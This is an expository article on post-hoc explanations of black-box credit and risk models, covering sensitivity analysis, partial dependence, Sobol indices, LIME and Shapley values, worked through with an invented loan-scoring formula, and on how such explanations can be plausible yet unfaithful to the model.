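# Post-hoc explanations of black-box decisions and the risk of spurious explanations in algorithmic accountability

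## Automated decisions, black boxes and explanations given afterwards

Banks, welfare offices and courts use statistical models to help them make decisions about people. These models use recorded facts about a person, such as income or past arrests, to estimate a risk, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a benefit claim is fraudulent. Some models are simple enough to fit on a printed page, but others are so complex or so closely guarded that the people who must judge them cannot follow how they get from the facts to the estimate. Researchers call these black-box models. When an applicant asks why a black-box model led to a refusal, the answer is often a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the decision that a second procedure produces afterwards.

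Work on these procedures became a research field, explainable artificial intelligence, around 2016. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, tie the date to a funding programme of DARPA, a US military research agency, and to the European Union's data protection regulation of the same year. They also cite critics, some of whom want the approach stopped for high-stakes decisions. Much of the dispute stems from the worry that an explanation can fit the decision, sound sensible and still misdescribe the model.

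### Scores, thresholds and weights

A scoring model is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each recorded property of a person, and returns a single number, the score f(x). According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), d is typically in the dozens or hundreds. A threshold τ turns the score into a decision. For example, a bank refuses a loan when f(x) > τ and grants it otherwise.

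Developers rarely write f by hand. They collect past cases with known outcomes and use a learning algorithm to search a large family of functions for the one whose outputs come closest to those outcomes. Readability does not affect the choice unless the developer restricts the search to functions a person can read, such as short scorecards or lists of rules. These models are interpretable because their own structure serves as the explanation.

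In a linear model the function is a weighted sum, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and each input has one fixed weight. If a missed payment carries a weight of 0.4, one more missed payment adds 0.4 to the score of every applicant, whatever else is in the file. The weighted inputs and the constant w₀ account for the whole score. Lenders have long used scorecards and other simple formulas. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that they have recently begun to use more complex machine learning models as well.

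A non-linear model has no such list of weights. The effect of an input can change with its level, as seems to happen with age in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company behind COMPAS describes it as a weighted sum, but Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, plotted scores from Broward County, Florida, against age and found that the lowest scores at each age follow a bent line. They estimate that each extra year lowers the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, but by only about 0.021 after 50.

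The effect of one input can also depend on other inputs, which statisticians call an interaction. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) borrow an example of this in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings thinks it is a bee. If they then hear that it has only two wings, they may decide it is a fly, but they will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. Separate weights for legs and wings cannot show whether the belief rests on the legs, the wings, or weakly on both.

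### Secrecy and complexity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term "black box" both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. COMPAS presents both difficulties, since it draws on 137 questionnaire variables and its owner does not publish the calculation. Publishing a secret scorecard would let readers see how it works, but most readers still could not understand a large neural network from its published internal values, which can number in the millions.

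In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models, which people can inspect and still not understand, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can understand without seeing why they should hold. Suppose a lender's model marked down everyone who applied at night. A good description of the model would reveal that rule, but it would not show that the rule was reasonable or fair. Selbst and Barocas argue that judging this requires looking at how the developers built the model and what choices they made.

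Opacity also depends on the observer. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a model may be transparent to its developers but opaque to a scientist in the field or a member of the public.

### What an explanation given afterwards looks like

The two dominant forms of post-hoc explanation are feature attributions and counterfactual explanations. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP, and SHAP builds on Shapley values from game theory. Put in ordinary language, an attribution might read "your low income counted against you". A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision, such as "with 10,000 euros more you would have got the loan".

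Both forms are usually local, meaning that they explain one decision, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. Bordt and colleagues say local explanations are preferred because there is no general way to summarise everything a black-box model does. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a simplified local explanation can be reliable around one case and misleading outside it. A refused applicant who passes the explanation on to a neighbour as a rule about the bank may therefore be giving bad advice.

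Language models now write the final text of some explanations. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a letter that claude-sonnet-4-6 wrote for a case in a German credit dataset. The letter puts the applicant's estimated risk at 70%, against a limit of 25%, and attributes this mostly to the loan's 48-month term, compared with an average of around 18 months for approved applicants. The paper rates the letter as fully faithful because the values, signs and ranking of the factors are all correct. But the signs and ranking come from a SHAP attribution, so the rating shows that the letter matches the attribution and leaves open whether the attribution describes the model well.

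### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating the two. They give the example of a text generator that learns to explain decisions by imitating explanations written by humans. Its explanations will tend to be convincing because it learned from convincing text, but they are not guaranteed to match what the model did to reach the decision. They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

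The judge also cannot detect the problem by reading more carefully, because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Human approval therefore measures only plausibility. Agreement with the truth about the world is not a test of faithfulness either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on language models that explain their own answers, notes that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's prediction is wrong. Such an explanation is useful because it can show where the error came from.

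Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation perfectly faithful to the original model would equal it, and nobody would then need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, she adds, and the recipient cannot tell which ones. This argument works well against an explanation meant to substitute for the whole model. It is less clearly decisive against a true statement about a single decision, which need not reproduce the rest of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg are closer to this second view, since they expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and regions of the input.

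### Spurious explanations and spurious correlations

A spurious explanation is a plausible account that fits the decision but names factors or relations that do not reflect how the model decides. Rudin offers COMPAS as a likely case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that the score was racially biased. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. If the true dependence on age is curved and the analyst fits a straight line, race can account for part of the age effect that the line misses. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their curved estimate of the age effect, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history.

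Their reconstruction is a conjecture too, and they concede that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm it. It does not settle whether the score is fair, since a model that is never given race as an input can still burden one group more than another. But it shows how a formula can predict a model's outputs fairly well and still give a wrong account of what the model uses.

A spurious correlation is a different fault, in the model itself. The learning algorithm picks up a pattern that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) retells a related case, in which a model gave pneumonia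 patients with asthma a low risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors knew that asthma made these patients vulnerable and sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who gets intensive care would have given these patients low priority when they needed it most.

A faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would look implausible, because it would list asthma among the factors the model treats as lowering the risk. A doctor who read it would rightly be alarmed. A spurious explanation might list age and blood pressure instead, and the fault in the model would go unnoticed.

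Experiments suggest that this danger arises in practice. Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to depend on planted signals, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and ran a study with 200 participants. None of the explanation methods they tried helped people who had not been told what to look for to notice this dependence. Some attribution methods also pointed to a planted signal in models that did not rely on it.

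Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and put a translucent watermark on some of the pictures. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first set came to depend on it. Their accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped being a clue. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark however the network had been trained, much as a simple edge-detection filter did. This shows that an explanation that looks correct can be correct by luck, since someone who saw the highlighted watermark would have been right to blame it in the first networks and wrong in the others, with no way to tell which were which. The results do not transfer directly to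 credit, because a table of loan data has no bright edges as an image does.

### Who asks, and what for

Developers want explanations so they can find errors like these, but applicants want them for other reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists these as understanding the decision, contesting it and altering future decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats contesting a past decision and altering future ones as separate purposes. In practice, the two can require different information. For example, a false record of an old default gives an applicant a reason to contest a refusal. If the record is accurate, the default may be the main cause of the refusal, but the applicant can't change it.

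Regulators and courts want to know whether the decision was lawful, and both European and American law impose duties to give reasons. Faithfulness matters most here because, as Shanklin and colleagues observe, a lender that could offer any innocuous reason could hide a refusal based on a protected characteristic such as race. The form of the explanation also matters. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that a table of model weights prepared for developers is of little use to a client, who may not understand it and cannot assume that it is faithful.

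Bordt and colleagues sort such situations by the interests of the parties. In a cooperative setting, the people giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing, as when a team debugs its own model. In an adversarial setting their interests conflict, and the standard example is a refused loan. The bank knows that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has little incentive to offer real insight into the model and some incentive to offer an account that is hard to dispute. The two settings can overlap, since the bank also loses business when a typing error turns away a good customer. Still, many technical papers on explanation methods assume cooperation, while the legal debate is mostly about adversarial settings, where a method that works in a cooperative setting may fail.

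### A loan model with a known rule

Nobody can check an explanation of a real black-box model against the correct one, but a small invented model makes this check possible. It has four inputs, each equal to 1 if a particular fact is true of the applicant and 0 if it is not.

| Fact about the applicant | Symbol | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | H | 4 points, but only together with U |
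| High card utilisation (most of the card limit in use) | U | the same 4 points, only together with H |
| Past delinquency (a seriously late payment) | D | 3 points |
| Many recent inquiries (lenders' requests to see the credit file) | I | 2.5 points |

The risk score is

s = −6 + 4·H·U + 3·D + 2.5·I,

and the bank refuses credit when s is above 0. The sizes of the effects follow an example in Shanklin and colleagues; the constant −6 is an addition for illustration. Delinquency and inquiries behave as they would in a linear model, since each adds a fixed amount to any applicant's score. History and utilisation interact. The product H·U equals 1 only when both facts hold, so high utilisation adds 4 points for an applicant with a short history and nothing for an applicant with a long one.

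In their example, the effects are changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default. A score of 0 therefore means that default is as likely as not, and the bank refuses anyone who scores higher. Suppose that the bank keeps the formula secret and an applicant for whom all four facts hold asks for credit. The score is −6 + 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 3.5, a default probability of about 97%, so the bank refuses.

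## Inferring reasons from how the output changes with the inputs

Most post-hoc methods rest on the idea that someone who cannot read a model can still change its inputs, watch the output, and treat whatever changes the output as the reason for it. Engineers, economists and environmental scientists have long done this with their own simulations, and call it sensitivity analysis. *Position Paper* (2023) argues that the methods for interpreting machine learning models are a form of sensitivity analysis, although the two fields developed largely separately. The approach works perfectly on some models and badly on others. The invented loan model illustrates both, because the approach works well for two of its inputs and badly for the other two.

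### Changing one fact at a time

The refused applicant has all four adverse facts and a score of 3.5. An applicant with none of them, the all-clear profile, scores −6, so there are 9.5 points to explain. The simplest test removes one adverse fact, keeps the other three, and records how far the score falls. A tester can also start from the all-clear profile and add one fact at a time. The table shows both results for the bank's actual rule and for a variant in which the 4-point penalty applies when *either* history or utilisation is adverse.

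| Fact changed | Actual rule: removed from refused applicant | Actual rule: added to all-clear profile | Variant: removed | Variant: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history (H) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| High utilisation (U) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Delinquency (D) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries (I) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum (true gap: 9.5) | 13.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 |

Under the actual rule, removal counts the joint penalty twice, because removing either history or utilisation eliminates it. Addition misses the penalty, so history and utilisation look irrelevant even though together they lower the score more than the delinquency does. Each number in the table correctly gives the effect of one change on the score, but it is a mistake to read the numbers as shares of the result.

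The variant produces the opposite pattern. Either fact is enough for the penalty, so the refused applicant's outcome is overdetermined, and removing only one fact changes nothing. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows the same effect in a tiny neural network whose output reaches its maximum as soon as one of two inputs is on. An applicant told that neither history nor utilisation had counted would be misled, since clearing both would lower the score to −0.5 and get the loan approved.

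The results differ again if we look at the decision instead of the score. Under the actual rule, removing either the short history or the high utilisation leaves a score of −0.5, and the bank lends. Removing the delinquency leaves 0.5 and removing the inquiries leaves 1, so the bank still refuses. Changing one input at a time therefore suggests that the delinquency played no part in the refusal, but removing it together with the inquiries leaves −2, well within the range where the bank lends.

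The tester has to choose which case to start from and which output to watch, and the model doesn't determine either choice. Shanklin and colleagues find the same problem in tests of whether an explanation is faithful. These tests can disagree partly because they compare the applicant with different altered cases.

### Gradients, flat stretches and thresholds

For a continuous input such as income, the tester can make the change vanishingly small. The change in output per unit of input then approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the slope of the output with respect to that input at the applicant's own values. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the inputs. Gradients are popular for neural networks because one backward pass computes every slope. The slope equals the input's weight in a linear model, but in a non-linear model it applies only near the applicant's values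 and can be very different further away.

The loan model shows how wrong a gradient can be. Its score s corresponds to a default probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p). At s = 3.5 that slope is about 0.028. If the delinquency could shrink gradually, its gradient would be 3 × 0.028, or about 0.085, which suggests that removing the delinquency lowers the default probability by 8.5 percentage points. Removing it actually lowers the probability from 97% to 62%, about four times as much. The curve is nearly flat where p is close to 0 or 1, so the gradient makes every input look unimportant for applicants in those ranges.

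Flat stretches like this are common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test on Inception, an image-recognition network, in which pictures were gradually brightened from black to normal. For most pictures, the score for the winning label levelled off at around a fifth of full brightness, and the slopes beyond that point carried little information. The paper's hypothesis is that slopes flatten when the network has learned a feature well and the case is far from the decision boundary, which would make gradients least helpful in clear-cut cases.

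Thresholds can cause two nearly identical cases to receive very different explanations. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit whose output is zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises one for one. A widely used attribution method multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input. At an input of 9.99, it attributes nothing to the input. At 10.01, it attributes 10.01 to the input and −10 to the constant term, although the output has risen by only 0.01. A yes-or-no decision is the extreme case, since its slope is zero everywhere except at the cut-off, where it is undefined.

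Shrikumar and colleagues propose comparing each input with a reference profile that the analyst chooses, instead of using the slope at a point. This method works even where the output is flat, and it removes the jump at 10. But they concede that the choice of reference is critical. The method also leaves open how to divide an effect that two inputs produce only together; Shapley values, for instance, would split the loan model's 4 joint points equally.

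### How little of the input space single changes reach

*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives the classic geometric argument against changing one input at a time. If three inputs are the dimensions of a cube, with the starting case at the centre, moving one input to its highest or lowest value leads to the middle of a face and never to a corner. Every point reached this way lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. The sphere's share of the volume shrinks rapidly as inputs are added, falling to 0.25% for ten inputs according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017). Even that figure overstates the coverage, because single changes only explore a cross of lines inside the sphere.

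The same thing happens with yes-or-no facts. Twenty such facts allow 1,048,576 different profiles, but changing one fact at a time from a single starting profile covers only 21 of them, including the starting profile.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that around a third used one-at-a-time methods. Such methods are adequate only when the model is linear, which the reviewers could confirm in fewer than one paper in ten. They think the methods appeal to people partly because the results are easy to interpret. If only one input changed, the change in the output must have come from that input. That reasoning is correct, which is probably why the practice survives, but it doesn't support any conclusion about what happens when two inputs change together.

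How much this matters depends on the claim. An applicant who wants to know about one refusal doesn't need a survey of a million profiles, many of which no real person has, but a regulator who wants to know how the model treats applicants in general needs something closer to that. A joint effect can also be missed even when it is very close to the starting profile. The penalty for history and utilisation, for example, is only two changes away from the all-clear profile.

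### Partial dependence

Global methods let the other inputs vary too. Partial dependence does this by averaging. To find the partial dependence of the score on input j, an analyst sets that input to a value v for every applicant in the data, leaves everything else in each file as it was, and averages the resulting scores:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) · Σᵢ f(v, other inputs of applicant i).

Repeating this for different values of v gives a curve. In the loan model, suppose 30% of applicants have high utilisation. Changing history from long to short raises the score by 4 points for those applicants and leaves it unchanged for the other 70%. The average score therefore rises by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points, although no applicant's score changes by that amount.

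When effects run in opposite directions the average can hide them completely. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a catalogue of such errors, simulated data from the rule

Y = 3X₁ − 6X₂ + 12X₂·[X₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if X₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and all three inputs range independently and evenly from −1 to 1. The slope of Y in X₂ is −6 for half the cases and +6 for the other half. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on 1,000 such cases, and its partial dependence curve for X₂ came out almost flat. Anyone who looked only at that curve would have dropped one of the strongest inputs from the explanation.

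They advise plotting the curve for each case as well as the average. In this example the individual curves fan out upwards and downwards, which shows that X₂ interacts with another input. To find out which one, the analyst has to plot pairs of inputs.

### Splitting up the variance

Variance decomposition gives each input a number for its share in how much the output varies across cases. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced the indices in 1993. The first-order index of input i is

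Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output among cases with a given value of Xᵢ. The index is the share of the variance in Y that fixing Xᵢ would remove on average.

Suppose Y = X₁·X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are independent and each has mean zero. If X₁ is 3, the average of Y is 3 times the average of X₂, which is 0. The average of Y is also 0 for every other value of X₁, so knowing X₁ doesn't change it, and S₁ = 0. By symmetry, S₂ = 0 too, so both inputs get an importance of zero even though together they completely determine Y.

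*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) credits Homma and Saltelli with the remedy, the total index of 1996:

Sᵢᵀ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The total index of Xᵢ is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every input except Xᵢ is fixed, and it includes all interactions involving Xᵢ. In the product example, both total indices equal 1. They add up to 2 because the sum counts interactions more than once, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) points out for total indices in general. The gap between an input's total index and its first-order index measures how much of its influence comes through interactions. Computing a separate index for every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical, since d inputs have 2ᵈ − 1 combinations.

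For the loan model, assume that each of the four facts holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Short history (H) | 15% | 29% |
| High utilisation (U) | 15% | 29% |
| Delinquency (D) | 33% | 33% |
| Inquiries (I) | 23% | 23% |

The two columns agree for delinquency and inquiries but differ for history and utilisation, which shows the interaction. Delinquency ranks first, yet removing it alone would not have reversed the refused applicant's decision, whereas removing either history or utilisation alone would have. The indices describe a population of applicants and cannot replace an explanation of a single case.

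The indices also depend on who applies. If only 10% of applicants have a short history and 10% have high utilisation, the total index for history drops from 29% to under 4%. The bank's formula has not changed, and a refused applicant with all four adverse facts would still get the loan if their history were not short.

### Correlated inputs and impossible applicants

Those calculations relied heavily on the assumption that inputs are independent. Real inputs are correlated, so changing one while holding the others fixed can produce an impossible case. Permutation importance, another popular global method, shuffles one column of the data among the applicants and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for a perfect predictor with squared error and independent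 inputs, this increase in error is twice the total index before division by the variance. They also warn that unrestricted shuffling can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. In credit data, it could assign six missed payments to someone who has never borrowed.

Shuffling one input on its own can create people unlike any in the training data, so the model's output for them is extrapolation. Watson repeats an example about a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, and if it predicts them badly, pregnancy will look important even when it has nothing to do with the outcome. Partial dependence has the same defect. König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, gives the example of thermometers at two neighbouring landmarks in Berlin,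 where varying one reading alone can put 20 degrees at one and minus 20 at the other.

The obvious fix is to vary an input only within the range that the person's other facts make plausible. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by converting each input to a bell-curve scale, then shuffling only the part of an input that the other inputs do not predict. In their example with two inputs correlated at 0.95, free shuffling produces test cases far from the data, while their procedure keeps them among the real points. Their proof that the new cases follow the original distribution requires the inputs to depend on each other in a particular way, known as a Gaussian copula. Loan files with many yes-or-no entries may well not meet this condition.

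Shuffling an input only within plausible limits, even when done perfectly, changes what the importance scores mean. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, shuffling one in this way barely alters it, so both can appear unimportant even if the model relies heavily on the pair. Some other conditional methods make the opposite error and give weight to an input the model never uses, because it predicts one that the model does use. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between breaking and keeping the correlations a catch-22, because breaking them tests the model on unfamiliar kinds of input and keeping them requires a further model of how the inputs relate.

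Watson thinks independent and conditional variation do not really conflict, because the first is right for auditing a model, for instance when someone suspects that it relies on race, and the second is right for learning about the world. This is convincing when race is an input, but less so when a lender leaves race out and uses a postcode that tracks it closely. Independent variation will then give race a score of exactly zero, which is accurate about the formula but of little use to someone looking for discrimination. Kumar and colleagues note that methods which credit indirect influence can help uncover such proxies.

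König gives an example in which the right answer depends on the purpose. Suppose a model computes x₁ + c·x₂ − c·x₃, and x₂ and x₃ are almost equal in all real cases. The last two terms nearly cancel, so x₁ alone accounts for nearly all of the model's behaviour in practice. But changing x₂ alone by one unit changes the output by c. A description of the model's ordinary behaviour can therefore leave out x₂, unless it also has to cover what happens if the link between x₂ and x₃ breaks.

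### Changing the output, knowing the rule, finding the cause

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what would change this output, what rule the model follows, and what causes the outcome in the world.

Varying the inputs is a good way to find what would change an output. If the model stays fixed, gives the same output for the same input, and can be queried repeatedly, a tester can make a change and observe the result. Any of three changes would have reversed the applicant's refusal: removing the short history, removing the high utilisation, or removing both the delinquency and the inquiries. A tester can establish that all three claims are true without a theory of the model.

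Getting from there to the rule is much harder, because different rules can produce the same responses. Consider a rival formula with no interaction in it:

s = −10 + 4·H + 4·U + 3·D + 2.5·I.

The rival formula gives the refused applicant 3.5, as the real one does, and responds in the same way when any single fact is removed. The two formulas refuse exactly the same applicants across all 16 possible profiles, so nobody who saw only the decisions could distinguish them. Their scores differ when history and utilisation are both clear. If the bank became more cautious and refused everyone scoring above −1, the real formula would refuse an applicant whose only adverse facts were a delinquency and many inquiries (score −0.5), but the rival would accept them (score −4.5). An explanation based on the rival would get this decision wrong despite having fitted every past one.

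How a model's output changes with its inputs is even weaker evidence about what causes the outcome in the world. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which they knew the causes and fitted a linear model with five inputs. The model accounted for about 94% of the variance in the outcome. Its weights for the five inputs were nearly equal, roughly a third each, although three of the inputs did not cause the outcome. In lending, people in financial trouble may run up credit card debt and later default. If the trouble causes both, an applicant who pays off a card with money from a relative could lower the score by 4 points without becoming any more likely to repay.

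A model can depend on inputs that have no connection to the outcome. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 columns of random numbers and a random target. SHAP attributions correctly showed that the model used the columns, while permutation importance on fresh data correctly showed that none of them helped predict the target.

Partial dependence has a causal meaning under strict conditions. The model must predict well, and the remaining inputs must be the right ones to adjust for, so that no hidden common cause distorts the comparison. Ruling out a hidden common cause requires knowledge of how borrowers come to default, which testing the model cannot provide.

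### Models for which variation is enough

In an additive model the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

f(x) = w₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

In an additive model, the output is a sum of functions gⱼ, one for each input. These functions can be nonlinear, but the effect of changing one input doesn't depend on the values of the others. The effects of changing inputs one at a time therefore add up exactly to the difference in output between two profiles, and partial dependence recovers each gⱼ apart from a constant. If the inputs are independent, the first-order and total sensitivity indices also coincide. Testing impossible combinations of inputs does little harm, because the other terms cancel when the tester compares two outputs. If the model is also linear, one slope per input describes its behavior completely. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou show in *Unrestricted Permutation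 forces Extrapolation* (2019) that permutation importance for a linear model fitted by least squares then depends only on the input's squared weight and its spread.

Delinquency and inquiries behave this way in the loan model, so they are 3 and 2.5 in every column of the first table.

It is hard to know when a black-box model is additive. Some checks are simple. The sum of 13.5 against a gap of 9.5 proves that the loan model is not additive, and individual curves that are not parallel would also be proof. Saltelli and colleagues recommend changing inputs in groups, which makes the effects in the loan model add up to the gap. Removing history and utilisation together lowers the score by 4, delinquency by 3 and inquiries by 2.5, for a total of 9.5. But the tester has to know which inputs belong together. Among 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and Molnar and colleagues caution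 that most methods for measuring interactions cannot identify those that involve more than two inputs.

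## How LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals build an explanation

A model with many inputs has too many input combinations to report, so every explanation method condenses the model's behaviour into a few statements. LIME fits a simple linear model to the model's outputs for altered copies of one case. Shapley values average each fact's effect over all the combinations it could join. A counterfactual search looks for the nearest case that would get a different decision. Here all three explain the loan model's refusal of the applicant with all four adverse facts and a score of 3.5.

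### LIME: a linear model fitted around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be nearly linear close to any one case. It requires the applicant's file and the ability to query the model, but not the model's formula. It works in five steps.

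1. Rewrite the file as on/off entries, with 1 for an entry left as it is and 0 for a changed one. For a number such as income, the usual software first cuts the range into bins, and "on" means that the value stays in the applicant's bin.
2. Generate altered files at random, 5,000 by default, and get the model's score for each.
3. Give each altered file the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the applicant's file and σ is a width that the analyst sets. Files further away than σ count for little.
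4. Find the linear function g that minimises the weighted sum of (f − g)², usually with a cap on how many inputs g may use.
5. Report the coefficients of g as the explanation.

In the loan model the four facts are already on/off entries, and D² is simply the number of changed facts. Suppose that the sample gives each of the 16 profiles the same chance. Every changed fact multiplies a profile's weight by e^(−1/σ²), so the weighted sample behaves as if each fact had stayed in the file independently with probability

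p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)).

Because the facts vary independently in this sample, each fact's coefficient is the average score with it minus the average score without it. The coefficient is 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries, whatever the width. A short history adds 4 points only when high utilisation is still in the file, which is true in a share p of cases, so its coefficient is 4p. The coefficient of high utilisation is also 4p, for the same reason.

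| Width σ² | p | History and utilisation, each | Delinquency | Inquiries | Place of history and utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.5 | Last |
| 6 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 3 | 2.5 | Last |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.9 | 3 | 2.5 | Between the other two |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | First |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 4 | 3 | 2.5 | First |

History and utilisation rank last when σ² is above about 1.96 and first when it is below about 0.91. A bank that reported the two largest coefficients would therefore cite the delinquency and the inquiries at a wide setting, but history and utilisation at a narrow one. The two letters would share no reasons, even though the applicant, model and method were the same.

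### Choosing the width

The software's default width depends only on the number of inputs, not on anything about lending. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives it as √(0.75d) for d inputs, while *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as 0.75√d. Either formula puts history and utilisation last, at about 2.2.

A narrower neighbourhood sounds more faithful to the individual case, but it has its own distortion. As the width approaches zero, the fitted function becomes

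g = −10 + 4·H + 4·U + 3·D + 2.5·I,

which is the rival formula from the previous section. LIME at its narrowest therefore loses the interaction and reproduces the double counting that comes from removing one fact at a time.

Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to telling a driver which way is north. Pointing works for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back, so the right answer depends on how far the driver plans to go. They also draw a curve for which the fitted line slopes up or down depending on the range it covers. This also happens with real data. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) halved the width on a German credit dataset, and a fifth of the coefficients changed sign.

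Checking how well g fits the model may not tell the analyst which width to choose. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this fit and showing it to users, but they concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the case. In the loan model, g accounts for 85% of the weighted variation in the score at the widest setting and 96% at σ² = 0.5, and few people would reject either figure. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared ways of dividing numerical inputs into ranges and found that LIME's attributions changed while its fit stayed essentially constant.

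LIME has some theoretical guarantees. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, its coefficients approach values given by a formula. For a linear model, these values are proportional to the true weights, and an input the model never uses gets zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality can differ between inputs. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a modified version of LIME, describes an experiment in which the model was equally sensitive to two inputs but LIME gave one a much larger coefficient. The paper advises against relying heavily on the size of the coefficients.

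The interaction disappears from the explanation, and so does the exact score. At the widest setting, g gives the applicant 2.5 instead of 3.5.

### Shapley values: dividing the gap between two scores

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing these values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used them to explain model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee introduced the version now in wide use, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

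The calculation starts from a comparison case and puts in the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. Since the result can depend on the order, the method averages over all orders. For n facts, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every group of facts that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the score when only the facts in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

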